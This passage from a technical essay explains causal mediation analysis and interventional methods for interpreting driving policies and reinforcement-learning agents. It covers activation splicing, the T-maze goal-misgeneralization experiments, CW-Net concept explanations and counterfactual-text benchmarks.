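The interventional indirect effect is how much braking would change if we shifted the whole distribution of M from its far-vehicle shape to its near-vehicle shape, regardless of which approach got which value. This effect is sometimes the more useful one to estimate. For example, Zhang, Shan and Li (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding*, study racial disparities in life satisfaction. Nobody can assign a person's race, but a policy could change how much discrimination a group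 experiences, and the interventional effect describes the result of such a change.

### The cross-world condition

The natural effects contain the term Y(near, M(far)), which combines a near vehicle with the representation from a far one. To estimate it from a log, the investigator needs a fourth condition on top of the three no-confounding conditions:

$$Y(\text{near}, m) \perp\!\!\!\perp M(\text{far}) \mid C$$

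Among approaches with the same C, the value M would take if the vehicle were far, M(far), must be unrelated to how hard the policy would brake if the vehicle were near and M were set to m, Y(near, m). Researchers call this a cross-world condition because M(far) and Y(near, m) can't both be observed in the same approach, where the vehicle is either far or near.

The same is true of a patient who either takes a drug or doesn't. Miles explains that no experiment can enforce the independence of M(far) and Y(near, m), and no data can refute it. Randomising the mediator does not help, because the experimenter then no longer sees how the treatment affects it. A structural causal model with independent noise terms for A, M and Y implies this independence, since M(far) then depends only on the noise in M, and Y(near, m) only on the noise in Y. But Miles also describes a weaker model, due to Robins,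 that assumes independence only between quantities from the same version of events. Anyone who chooses the stronger model for convenience is therefore making an assumption that no trial could check.

The condition normally fails when the treatment affects a concept that influences both another concept and the outcome. Let L be a "hazard lights" representation. Bringing the van closer changes L, which raises M and also makes the policy brake through a path that bypasses M, so L is a treatment-induced confounder. Y(near, m) depends on how L responds to a near van, and M(far) depends on how L responds to a far one. Because both responses involve the same van, Y(near, m) and M(far) are normally dependent.

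Recording L doesn't solve the problem. Suppose every van has its hazard lights on, half of them with large lamps and half with small ones, and nobody records the lamp size. There are two policies:

- Policy P detects large lamps at any distance and never detects small ones.
- Policy Q detects large lamps only from far away, because they overexpose the image close up, and small lamps only from close up.

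In both policies, M comes on whenever L does, and the car brakes hard only if the vehicle is near and both L and M are on. So in both logs, L and M are on together in half of the approaches at each distance, and the car brakes hard in half of the near approaches and none of the far ones. The total effect is 50 points for either policy.

The natural direct effect is the change in braking when the van comes near but M keeps its far-vehicle value. Under policy P, L and M are both on for large-lamp vans, so the car still brakes in half of the approaches. The direct effect is 50 points and the indirect effect is zero. Under policy Q, L is on only for small lamps and M only for large ones, so the car never brakes. The direct effect is zero and the indirect effect is 50 points. If a fault made M behave as though the van were far away, the car would brake as usual under policy P and not at all under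 policy Q, even though the two policies' logs are identical.

Zhang and colleagues confirm that treatment-induced confounding usually leaves natural effects unidentified, even when the confounder is measured. Extra assumptions can make them identifiable, for instance that the treatment and the mediator don't interact. Another option is to settle for path-specific effects, which separate the routes from treatment to outcome and which Zhang and colleagues credit to Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005). *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators* (2025) describes which of these an analyst can recover. In the driving case, the recoverable effects include the joint effect through L and M and the effect that passes through M but not L. The analyst can't recover the whole effect through M, because that would require L to be in two different states at once.

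Interventional effects remain available if the log includes L:

$$\mathrm{IIE} = \sum_{c,\,l,\,m} E[Y \mid \text{near}, l, m, c]\;P(l \mid \text{near}, c)\,\big(P(m \mid \text{near}, c) - P(m \mid \text{far}, c)\big)\,P(c)$$

The formula averages over L as it occurs with near vehicles and redraws M separately, so it never needs L in two states. Zhang and colleagues extend it to an L that nobody recorded, if the data contain two suitable proxies. However, the resulting effects may not describe either policy. For both P and Q, the interventional indirect effect is zero, because M is on equally often at each distance. The direct effect is 25 points, because a redrawn M coincides with L only half the time. The two effects add up to 25 points, although the van raises hard braking by 50.

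### Running the impossible combination

Slides from ViCBiostat (2020), a biostatistics group, describe natural effects as resting on interventions that nobody could ever perform, unless the treatment splits into components that act along separate pathways. That is a fair description of medicine. It doesn't hold for the inside of a neural network, where an engineer can perform the intervention in a few steps:

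1. Render the same scene twice, once with the van far away and once with it near.
2. Run the policy on the far scene and save the value of M.
3. Run the policy on the near scene, but overwrite M with the saved value before the later layers use it.
4. Record the braking, which is Y(near, M(far)) for that approach.

Subtracting the ordinary far-scene braking from the spliced result gives the direct effect for this one approach, and subtracting the spliced result from the ordinary near-scene braking gives the indirect effect. Averaging each over many approaches gives the natural effects. This requires no cross-world condition, because the engineer has both M(far) and Y(near, m) for every scene and doesn't have to assume anything about how they are related. She would find the difference between policies P and Q almost immediately.

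The hazard lights don't complicate this, because L keeps its near-scene value where it affects the brakes directly, while the imported M reflects the far scene. She can also isolate a single path. To exclude the hazard lights' influence on M, she runs the near scene with L fixed at its far-scene value, saves the resulting M, and splices it in.

Miles writes that individual indirect effects are never identified, because nobody can observe both mediator values for the same subject. This is true of patients, but an engineer can run a network on two versions of one input from an identical starting state, provided she also fixes any random numbers it uses. She then learns how the network responds to a state spliced from the two runs, which may be unlike any state it reaches on its own.

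World-level claims don't get this benefit. Suppose an investigator suspects that a double-parked van made a cyclist swerve, and that the car braked for the cyclist. The cyclist's path is now the mediator. To find the natural direct effect, she needs to know how the car would respond with the van in place and the cyclist riding as he would have without it. She could have someone ride a chosen path past the van, but she doesn't know which path the cyclist would have taken, because the van was there that day. A simulator can supply both paths, and the splice works there too, but the result describes a simulated cyclist, and how well it applies to the real one depends on the simulator.

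An engineer who can replay inputs has little reason to settle for an interventional effect of a single representation just because the natural effect is hard to identify. The interventional effect is often the best option available to someone who has only a log, or whose mediator is something out on the street.

### Dividing an effect among several concepts

With several concepts, the usual aim is to give each one its share. Vansteelandt and Daniel (2017), in *Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators*, extended interventional effects to this case. For J concepts, the decomposition is

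$$\text{Total} = \text{Direct} + \sum_{j=1}^{J} \mathrm{IE}_j + \text{Residual}$$

The main advantage of interventional effects is that they require few assumptions about the concepts themselves. *Heterogeneous Indirect Effects for Multiple Mediators using Interventional Effect Models* (2019) points out that the effects stay identifiable even if nobody knows which mediators influence which, or if the mediators share hidden common causes. This suits a network whose concepts all come from the same layers. The three no-confounding conditions must still hold for the concepts taken together. They fail if a hidden factor influences a concept and also affects the brakes other than through the recorded concepts.

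To define the effect of one concept, somebody has to decide where to hold the others. Loh, Moerkerke and colleagues (2020), in *Non-linear Mediation Analysis with High-dimensional Mediators whose Causal Structure is Unknown*, hold them at their old values, meaning their distributions under the original treatment:

$$\mathrm{IE}_j = E[Y(\text{far}, \tilde M_j(\text{near}), \tilde M_{-j}(\text{far}))] - E[Y(\text{far}, \tilde M_j(\text{far}), \tilde M_{-j}(\text{far}))]$$

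The tilde marks a random draw, made separately for each concept, and −j means every concept except j. According to Loh and colleagues, Vansteelandt and Daniel used a different rule. They numbered the concepts and, for concept j, held lower-numbered concepts at their new values and higher-numbered ones at their old values, so the shares can depend on an arbitrary numbering. Rountree and colleagues instead attribute the all-old rule to Vansteelandt and Daniel. Loh and colleagues are the more reliable source on this, since Vansteelandt is one of them. Anyone who cites "interventional indirect effects" for a network should state the rule, because the name doesn't identify it.

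In a linear model without interactions, the rule makes no difference. Each concept's share is the treatment's overall effect on that concept multiplied by the concept's coefficient in the outcome equation, and the residual is zero. With interactions, the residual can be nonzero, and Loh and colleagues divide it into two parts.

One part arises when the treatment changes how the concepts vary together. Suppose the policy brakes hard only when two concepts are both on, and each is on in half of all approaches, whatever the vehicle's distance. If the concepts come on independently when the vehicle is far away but always together when it is near, the policy brakes hard in a quarter of far approaches and half of near ones. The near vehicle thus raises hard braking by 25 percentage points without changing how often either concept is on. Every single-concept effect is zero, and Loh and colleagues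 assign the 25 points to the concepts' "mutual dependence". The other part, which they call the remainder, arises when the effect of changing several concepts together differs from the sum of the effects of changing each alone.

A concept's share of the effect can also mislead when concepts influence one another. Loh and colleagues explain that the share covers the effect that reaches the concept by any path from the treatment and then passes directly from the concept to the outcome. Suppose the van switches on L, L switches on M, and M makes the car brake. M gets the whole effect and L gets none, because changing L while holding M fixed does nothing. If L is the hazard-lights concept, a user who read that it contributed 0% might remove it as useless, and the car would stop braking for vans. This can't happen in the network that Rountree and colleagues built, because an encoder produces all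 the concepts in parallel, but it can in other designs they mention, where some concepts are inputs to others.

### Two concepts that work only together

The choice of rule matters most when a policy needs a combination of concepts. Let M₁ be "vehicle is stationary" and M₂ "vehicle is in our lane", and suppose the policy brakes only when both are on:

$$Y = M_1 \times M_2$$

The treatment replaces a moving vehicle in the next lane with a stationary one in our lane, so both concepts and Y go from 0 to 1. There is no direct effect and no randomness.

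Switching M₁ on while the other concept keeps its old value gives 1 × 0 = 0, so M₁'s effect is 0. The same goes for M₂. The residual is therefore 1, and all of it is remainder. *Causal mediation analysis in presence of multiple mediators uncausally related* (2018) notes that, in general, single effects don't sum to the joint effect when mediators interact on the additive scale.

Under the numbering rule, M₁ gets 0 and M₂ gets 1, because M₁ is already on when M₂ is considered. If the numbers are swapped, M₁ gets 1 and M₂ gets 0. Averaging over both orders gives each concept 0.5 and leaves no residual. This average is the Shapley value, which Rountree and colleagues use when they evaluate their network.

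A policy could also follow other rules that produce the same braking in both situations. It might set its braking to the average of the two concepts, or brake fully if either one is on.

| Rule the policy follows | Each effect, other concept at old value | Residual | Each effect, averaged over orders | Braking lost if one concept fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Half from each | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
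| Either is enough | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |

If a car brakes only when both concepts are present, a dashboard that used old values and left out the residual would show the driver that neither concept had any influence, even while the car braked hard. Including the residual makes the explanation accurate but less tidy, since it shows that neither concept was enough by itself and that the combination accounted for the whole effect.

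The average is the same for all three policies, although it sounds more natural ("half because it was stationary, half because it was in our lane"). A developer who relied on it might expect to lose half of the braking if the lane concept failed, but she would lose all of it under the first rule and none under the third. To predict the result of a repair or a fault, she needs the effect of one concept with the others at their new values, shown in the last column. The averaged shares are reasonable for dividing credit, such as ranking dozens of concepts by importance.

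### An indirect effect with no mediated case

Miles has a more basic objection to interventional effects. He argues that an indirect effect should be zero whenever the treatment doesn't affect the outcome through the mediator in any individual case, a requirement he calls the sharp null criterion. Natural indirect effects meet this criterion, but interventional ones can fail it.

In the earlier policy, vans raise M only by day and the brakes respond to M only at night, so no van acts through M. Suppose M is either on or off and half of all approaches happen at night. If M is redrawn at random from all approaches with a near vehicle, half of the draws are "on", and the car brakes when one of these is assigned to a night-time approach. If M is redrawn from approaches with a far vehicle, it is always off. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percentage points. Miles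 shows in his own counterexample that the false effect can come arbitrarily close to this size, in either direction.

Recording the time of day removes the error, provided the draws for night-time approaches come only from other night-time approaches. Loh and colleagues define the effect using draws that ignore covariates, to avoid having to model many mediators at once, so their definition would still give 25 points.

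The problem is harder when the treatment itself reveals the relevant variable. Suppose half of the vans have hazard lights on, which the camera can make out only from close up. When the camera detects the lights, M comes on, but the policy is already braking for them. When a near van has no lights on, M stays off, though the policy would brake if M came on. Again no van acts through M, and again the interventional indirect effect is 25 points. The investigator can't use the log to sort the far approaches by whether the van had its lights on, so she can't restrict the draws as she did with daylight. Miles tried two ways of making the draws depend on such a variable, and neither met his criterion.

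In 2017, VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, who helped develop interventional effects, anticipated this kind of case and called it extremely unusual. It requires that the individuals whose mediator the treatment changes don't overlap with those whose outcome the mediator changes. Miles replies that excluding such cases requires an additional assumption. He also shows that even if the two groups overlap, the interventional effect can have the wrong sign when every individual effect has the same sign. Both problems disappear if the treatment and mediator don't interact, but analysts can then identify natural effects too, so they have little reason to avoid them.

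*Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) accepts the objection and proposes different effects that are meant to satisfy the criterion, based on what it calls information transfer interventions. Miles doesn't want to abandon the interventional effect, which correctly describes what would happen if somebody redrew the mediator at random. He objects only to reading it as a mechanism. His example compares two HIV drug regimens, with patients' adherence as the mediator and a difference of 0.14 percentage points in the risk of treatment failure. Without further assumptions, he says, such a figure would not be evidence that adherence mediated the effect for any patient.

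"Extremely unusual" may be true of patients, but it is less reassuring for driving policies, because engineers add backup routes on purpose. They make the brakes respond to one signal where another is unreliable, and a concept may then react mainly in scenes where the policy no longer depends on it. An engineer with access to the network can check for this by splicing the far-scene M into each near scene. In the hazard-lights case, the braking would stay the same in every near scene, so she would know that the 25 points came from the redrawing.

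## Changing the concept in the environment or the input

Unlike splicing representations, testing a world-level claim does not require access to the network. Most of the difficulty is in changing the stopped vehicle without changing anything else.

### Varying one feature at random

Suppose the claim is that a stopped vehicle ahead makes the car brake. The procedure has four steps:

1. Name the feature and the values to compare, precisely enough that a stranger could set them. An example is "a white van, stationary, in the car's lane, 20 metres ahead" against "the same lane, empty".
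2. Before each run, pick one of the values by lot, whatever the weather, the time of day or the stretch of road.
3. Check that nothing else changed along with the feature.
4. Record the behaviour in every run, including the uneventful ones, and compare the averages.

Drawing lots deals with confounders, recorded or not, but it gives no protection if the third step fails. If the crew sets out a warning triangle every time it parks the van, and the policy responds to both in a linear way, then even an unlimited number of runs yields

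$$\text{measured effect} = b_{\text{van}} + \delta\, b_{\text{triangle}}$$

where each b is the effect of one object on the braking and δ is the average number of triangles that come with a van.

The engineer can look for other things that change along with the van by comparing recordings from runs with and without it. She can also run a placebo, in which the crew drives the van out, waits the usual time and drives it back before the test car arrives. If the car behaves differently after a placebo than after no visit at all, something about the visit other than the van's presence affects the car.

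Some things that change along with a feature should be counted as part of it, though. A van casts a shadow and hides the kerb behind it. If the question is whether vans make the car brake, those effects should be included, because real vans have them too. A warning triangle should be left out, because most real vans come without one. But if the claim is that the policy recognises vehicles rather than just reacting to dark patches on the tarmac, the shadow is a rival explanation, and the engineer needs some runs with a shadow and no van. She therefore has to settle the exact claim before she can decide what "nothing else" covers.

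### Grass, sand and a reward pill

The T-maze experiment of Déletang and colleagues follows this procedure in a simulator to find out whether an agent goes to the reward pill or chooses its direction by the floor type, grass or sand. Agent A trained only in mazes where the floor was sand and the pill was on the left, or the floor was grass and the pill was on the right. Agent B trained in all four combinations of floor type and pill position. The analyst doesn't know how either agent was trained.

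For each run, the researchers chose at random between the two kinds of maze in which floor and pill go together. They put the agent at the start, then decided at random whether to move the pill to the other end. The agent walked until it reached either end. To test the floor, they changed the floor at random instead. They estimated these probabilities from 1,000 rollouts, or complete runs:

| Event | Agent A | Agent B |
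|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the pill happens to be on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Goes right when the pill happens to be on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Goes left when the analyst puts the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Goes right when the analyst puts the pill on the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Goes left when the analyst sets the floor to grass | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Goes right when the analyst sets the floor to sand | 0.987 | 0.497 |

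In ordinary mazes, the agents are nearly indistinguishable. When the analyst places the pill on the left, agent A reaches it only 53.6% of the time, while agent B still reaches it 99.6% of the time.

Agent A hardly responds to the pill. It goes left in 53.6% of runs when the pill is on the left and in 52.7% (1 − 0.473) when the pill is on the right. The difference is less than one percentage point, so the 53.6% is not evidence of a weak preference for the pill. Changing the floor moves A's chance of going left from 1.3% to 99.6%. For agent B, the pill makes a difference of about 99 points and the floor about one. Déletang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but in 1,000 runs a difference of one point could easily be chance.

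Agent B may have found the pill in every run. The estimates start from a flat prior, which has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to the results, so 250 successes in 250 runs would give a score of 251/252, or 0.996.

The floor labels contain an error. An agent trained on grass with the pill on the right should go right on grass, but the published table shows agent A going left. Someone may have swapped the labels, since grass marks the left-hand reward in the report's next experiment. Agent A's direction depends on the floor under either reading.

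### Why observation could not have settled it

Let T be the end the agent chooses, R the position of the pill and F the floor. Déletang and colleagues compute the effect of placing the pill on the left with the adjustment formula:

$$P(T{=}\text{left} \mid do(R{=}\text{left})) = \sum_{f} P(T{=}\text{left} \mid F{=}f, R{=}\text{left})\,P(F{=}f)$$

This is the same averaging an investigator would do with roadworks. In the causal diagram, an unobserved factor sets both the pill and the floor but affects the agent only through them, so comparing cases with the same type of floor removes the confounding.

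The formula is correct, but it can't be computed from ordinary mazes. It requires knowing how often the agent goes left on each of the two floors when the pill is on the left. One of those floors never occurs with a left-hand pill, so positivity fails and one of the formula's two terms has no data.

If each floor appears in half the mazes, the term with data contributes 0.5 × 0.996, and the other could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5. Ordinary runs, however many there are, can therefore only place the answer between 49.8% and 99.8%. Agent A lies near the bottom of this range and agent B near the top. The researchers created the missing mazes by moving the pill.

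Software can easily hide a gap like this. A flat prior fills an empty cell with 0.5, so an analyst who ran the same code on ordinary mazes alone would get 0.498 + 0.25, or about 75%, for both agents. That looks like a moderate effect of the pill, but half of the calculation is based on no runs. An analyst should count the cases in each cell before trusting an adjusted estimate.

### Features that are harder to think of

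Moving the pill showed that agent A ignored it, but not what A was following instead. Somebody had to think of the floor as a possible cue. Déletang and colleagues admit that the floor was easy to spot by eye, that the cue may not be as easy to spot elsewhere, and that the method takes a lot of human labour.

Sometimes the important feature is one that the agent produces itself. In another of their mazes, a floor cue at the start of a wide corridor indicates which way to turn at the far end, and the agent can see only one tile around it. Two agents each turned correctly in about 98% of runs or more. The researchers then pushed each agent to the opposite wall near the end of the corridor. The agent with an internal memory still turned correctly 99.6% of the time. The agent without memory did so only 10.7% of the time after one cue and 0.4% after the other. Only the push revealed that this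 agent had been storing the cue by walking along one wall or the other.

The effect of a feature can also depend heavily on which values the analyst compares. One agent learned to collect a reward that always lay in the southern part of a room, and it succeeded 96.5% of the time on the usual test cases. When the researchers moved the reward, the agent succeeded in 71.1% of runs with the reward in the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north. An analyst who tested only the west would have greatly overestimated the policy's robustness.

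Combining the effects of two manipulations raises the difficulties of mediation again. In a fourth environment, the reward is behind a door that is sometimes closed and can be opened with a key. Closing the door raised the share of runs in which the agent took the key from 51.3% to 99.8%. Making the agent take the key, rather than leave it, raised the share in which it got the reward from 49.7% to 97.9%. Déletang and colleagues combine the two results into an effect of 0.234 for the path from door to key to reward.

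But the second comparison averages over open and closed doors. An agent without the key presumably fails at closed doors and succeeds at open ones, which would explain the 49.7%. The effect through the key would then be a little under 0.5 when the door is closed and zero when it is open. The reported 0.234 is close to the average of these two effects and doesn't describe either case.

### Two earlier warnings

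Researchers already knew of failures like the grass-following agent's. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies policies that learn by copying an expert. Its best-known example is a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. An imitator that can see the light may learn to brake when it is on, which predicts the expert's behaviour very well but is useless when the imitator has to drive. In the paper's experiments, giving the imitator the expert's previous action improved its predictions on held-out data but made it perform worse when it acted for itself. Held-out data from the same expert contain the same correlation, so they can't reveal the mistake. To fix this, the researchers trained one policy that could work with many different subsets of the inputs, then found the right subset by either letting the policy act or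 questioning the expert.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) found a similar problem in agents that learn from reward. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, jumping obstacles as competently as before. Applying the second step of the procedure above during training instead of testing reduced the failure considerably, even when only a small share of the training levels had the coin in a random place.

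Later work has mostly tried to prevent the failure. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, trained imitators to discard surplus information about the expert's previous action. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, favoured training levels on which the agent's reward fell furthest short of what was achievable. These tend to be the rare levels where the intended goal and its stand-in differ. Both methods still need some data in which the two differ. If coin and wall always coincided, as pill and floor did for agent A, the second method would have no such levels to favour.

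### A real car, a cone and a cyclist

Manipulating a real road is much harder. The best-known attempt is by Kenny and colleagues, whose self-driving car uses a system called CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network). Their paper appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in *Nature* in September 2026. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* explains that the researchers insert CW-Net into the middle of an existing planner, the network that chooses the car's path. CW-Net turns the planner's internal summary of the scene into concepts such as "close to cyclist", which the last stage of the planner has to use. The training data consisted of 130 million labelled driving scenes.

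In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle" although no vehicle was there. The researchers then removed the cone and the car still stopped, according to *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026). Tomov, a co-author, works at Motional, the company that built the car.

This is a proper intervention on the environment, and a single run is enough to refute the claim that the car stopped only because of the cone. But it doesn't show that the cone had no influence. The car might have braked earlier or harder with the cone there, or the cone and something else might each have been enough to stop it. Ruling these out would take repeated runs with and without the cone, recording how the car braked as well as whether it stopped.

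The test also doesn't show that the stopped-vehicle concept was responsible. Removing the cone ruled out one explanation, and the display only suggested another. The engineers could investigate what in the scene triggered the concept by changing other things at the same spot, such as a road marking or a barrier. Tomov attributes the imagined vehicle to the planner's past training data. That could well be right, but the direct test would be to compare planners trained with and without the suspect data.

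In another event in the preprint, the car was near parked vehicles, and the intervention was to drive it away from them. This increases the distance to them, but it also changes the car's position in the lane, perhaps its heading, and everything in view of its cameras. A change in behaviour could come from any of these. Towing the parked vehicles away and leaving the car where it was would be a cleaner test. If that isn't possible, the driver could move the car by the same amount along the row of vehicles, so that the view changes but the distance to the nearest one doesn't.

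Even a clean test would not have supported the explanation shown on the car's display during that event. The car was running a variant of CW-Net that computed its concepts alongside the planner, so the concepts had no influence on the driving. At best, they could have been a good indicator of what the planner was responding to.

In the cyclist test, the car stopped for the cyclist while the cyclist concept stayed below 1%, and accounts differ on why. According to MIT News, the model wasn't properly configured to detect him. The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the car's perception system did detect him, but the experimental planner wasn't set up to take cyclists as an input. In Tomov's account, which agrees with The Rundown's, the backup system had to brake because the planner chose paths that would have hit the cyclist.

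The cleanest way to confirm that the cyclist caused the stop would be to repeat the approach without him. The low rating alone could not have established that the planner was ignoring him. The planner might have been avoiding him through another concept, such as "close to pedestrian", while the cyclist concept missed him. Only a later analysis of the braking settled the question. The low rating was still useful before then, because it made the safety driver more careful.

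Tomov's account of the cyclist is a counterexample to his own claim about the system: "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it." To find out what the planner would do, an engineer could replay the approach in a simulator with the backup switched off.

### What the user studies measured

Kenny and colleagues also tested whether the explanations helped people predict the car's behaviour. The preprint has a study with 120 participants, but the published figures are different. According to The Rundown, one online study had nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts, and a separate study analysed 99 people after attention checks. In the second study, people predicted the car's behaviour better with concept explanations than with a display of speed and steering, including during surprising events.

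A concept can help people make such predictions without causing anything, just as a barometer helps people predict rain. In the larger study, the concepts could not have caused the car's movements because a human was driving the car in the public-road recordings.

An explanation can persuade people without being true. The preprint excludes a fourth event from its set because the fault lay in the trajectory generator, which proposes possible paths, and not in the part that CW-Net explains. The explanation swayed participants for that event too, so a test based on persuasion would have counted it as a success.

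### Editing the input instead

Often the analyst has no simulator and cannot rebuild the scene. She may have only a photograph, a dashcam frame or a piece of text. She can still edit this input and run the model on both versions. This intervenes on the input, since the model receives the edited version. Whether it also intervenes on the concept depends on the edit.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) gave the quantity a name in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. For a classifier f, an image X and a concept C that is present or absent,

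$$\mathrm{CaCE} = E[f(X) \mid do(C{=}1)] - E[f(X) \mid do(C{=}0)]$$

To estimate it, they trained a generator, a model that produces images, with the concept as one of its inputs. One version of the method generates new images with the concept switched on or off. The other compresses a real image into a code and decodes that code twice, once with the concept and once without. The second version has a practical advantage because both images in the pair pass through the decoder. Decoding tends to blur an image, and a classifier might react to the blur, but much of that reaction should cancel when the two images are compared.

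A generator trained on confounded data, however, can reintroduce the confounding. In the earlier linear model, cones affect both how near the vehicle is and how hard the policy brakes. In its logs, a vehicle one unit nearer comes with 0.5 more units of cones on average. A generator that has learned these logs well will therefore add 0.5 units of cones when it moves the vehicle one unit nearer. The policy then brakes 0.5 harder for the vehicle and another 0.5 for the cones, so the analyst reports an effect of 1.0 instead of 0.5. Intervening on the policy's input has given the same wrong answer as the regression without a record of cones.

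A more accurate generator makes this worse, because it reproduces the correlation more faithfully. Keeping the code fixed can help if the code includes the cones but not the vehicle. But training rewards a generator for realistic images, which it can produce whether it stores the cones in the code or with the vehicle. When cones and vehicle always occur together, nothing in the data favours storing the cones in the code. If a generator trained on agent A's training mazes were used to move the pill, it would very likely change the floor too. Agent A would follow the floor to the pill, and the test would wrongly classify it as a pill-seeker.

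An edit can be checked by labeling everything in the edited image that might matter, without relying on the generator for the labels. This detects a change in cones only if cones are among the things labeled. Another limit for a driving policy is that an edited frame shows only the policy's first reaction, because it can't supply the frames that would follow once the car brakes.

### Counterfactual text

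Text is easier to edit than a photograph because people can rewrite it themselves. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of about 15,000 texts, consisting of about 2,300 restaurant reviews and their rewrites. Paid writers edited the reviews to change one aspect at a time, such as the food or the noise, and keep the rest the same. Other people then rated each aspect of each text, which is the third step of the procedure, checking what else changed. The difference in a model's output between an original and its rewrite serves as a reference for testing methods that estimate the effect without human edits. Several published methods did no better than looking up another review with the desired combination of aspects.

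Because human rewriting is expensive, language models now do most of it. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) prompted a model to change one concept while keeping named confounding concepts fixed. This makes the assumption visible, because the prompt lists the confounders the analyst thought of, but it does not control for any that are missing from the list.

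The same technique can test a language model's explanations of its own answers. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) used a second model to alter concepts in a question, estimated how much each alteration changed the first model's answers, and compared the results with the concepts presented as important in its explanations. In questions designed to reveal social bias, some explanations left out the influence of a person's social group. In medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

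*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for concept-based explanations of language models, takes its reference from a structural causal model of how the concepts in a text depend on one another, rather than from human edits. It changes one concept, carries the change through the equations, and only then has a language model write the text. Changing one concept can therefore change others, but only those that depend on it in the equations. The causal structure is known because it was invented, which also makes the texts synthetic, so a method that does well on the benchmark could still fail on real documents.

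Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) assume that edits will be imperfect. In *RATE*, they study reward models, which score the responses of language models during training, and ask how much a quality such as positive sentiment raises the score. Suppose positive sentiment adds 1.0 to the score and correct spelling adds 0.6, but the model that rewrites the responses also fixes any spelling mistakes. Rewriting a badly spelled negative response as a positive one then raises the score by 1.6, while rewriting a badly spelled positive response as a negative one lowers it by only 0.4. Both figures differ from the true effect of sentiment, 1.0, because they include the effect of correcting the spelling.

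Their solution is to have the model rewrite the negative text as positive, then rewrite that as negative again. Both rewritten texts have correct spelling, and the difference between them is 1.0. An image editor could similarly remove the van from a frame and then paint it back in.

This cancels changes that the editor makes every time, but not changes that depend on the direction of the edit. If the rewriting model adds exclamation marks whenever it makes a text positive and removes them whenever it makes one negative, the two rewritten texts will differ in exclamation marks, just as positive and negative reviews do in its training data. An image editor that adds cones whenever it adds a van and removes them whenever it removes one has the same fault, and repeating the edits doesn't fix it. To separate the van from the cones, the analyst needs pictures of vans without cones or cones without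 vans, and somebody has to recognise that cones might matter before looking for such pictures.

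## Explaining a policy from its recorded behaviour over time

A log of a drive, unlike an edited frame, records what followed the policy's first reaction. This makes it harder to interpret than a single decision, because each action changes the situation, which affects both later concepts and later actions.

Robins described this problem in epidemiology in 1986, in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, using workplace exposures as the example. Workers who leave the job have no further exposure, and disabled workers tend to leave, so leaving is related to both later exposure and death. If earlier exposure caused some of the disability, leaving is also partly a result of that exposure. *Enhancing causal inference in population-based neuroimaging data in children and adolescents* gives a newer example, in which cannabis use may affect the brain and lead to more drinking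 later, but earlier drinking may have led to the cannabis use.

### Hidden causes in a driving log

One common hidden cause is the policy's own memory. Déletang and colleagues model an agent that updates its memory state from its previous memory and the new observation, then samples each action based on the memory state alone. Suppose a policy passed a roadworks sign ten seconds ago, and the current frame shows an empty road. The memory of the sign might both strengthen the "stopped vehicle" representation and make the policy more likely to brake.

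Unlogged sensors cause a similar problem. A company might store the camera images but discard the radar readings to save space. If the radar detects something that raises the representation and also triggers the brakes by another route, the representation and the braking will be correlated in the log, but their common cause will be missing from it.

The third cause is another controller, either a human driver or a backup system like the one that stopped for the cyclist. If the log doesn't mark takeovers, the analyst will attribute the other controller's braking to the policy. Deleting the takeovers doesn't fully solve this, because they happen mostly in dangerous situations, so the remaining drives are unusually safe. *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes a ride-hailing company whose log mixes an automated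 policy's actions with interventions by staff, who discourage bookings during thunderstorms or concerts. The log doesn't record these events.

### Ignorability for a sequence

Robins extended ignorability to treatments that repeat. Let C₁ and C₂ (no relation to the recorded conditions C) be whether the "stopped vehicle" representation is on at a first and a second moment. Let L be a feature of the situation in between, and let Y be whether the policy brakes hard at the end. The conditions are

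$$Y(c_1,c_2) \perp\!\!\!\perp C_1, \qquad Y(c_1,c_2) \perp\!\!\!\perp C_2 \mid C_1, L$$

Among approaches with the same recorded history, whether the concept comes on next must be unrelated to how the policy would brake under any fixed sequence of concept values. Both requirements are also conditional on anything recorded before the first moment.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a version of the "no unmeasured confounder" condition in which the treatments are actions. The recorded history must contain every variable in the model that the logged actions responded to, and any remaining randomness in an action must be independent of the randomness in everything else. The first requirement fails if, for example, the analyst leaves out a state that the logged policy used.

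A good description of the current state doesn't rule out unmeasured confounding. Reinforcement learning usually assumes the Markov property, which means that once the current state is known, the past adds no information about the future. Bareinboim and colleagues show that logged data can have this property and still be confounded. In one of their examples, both actions look equally good in each of two states under a model fitted to passive observations, although one rule for choosing between them is best.

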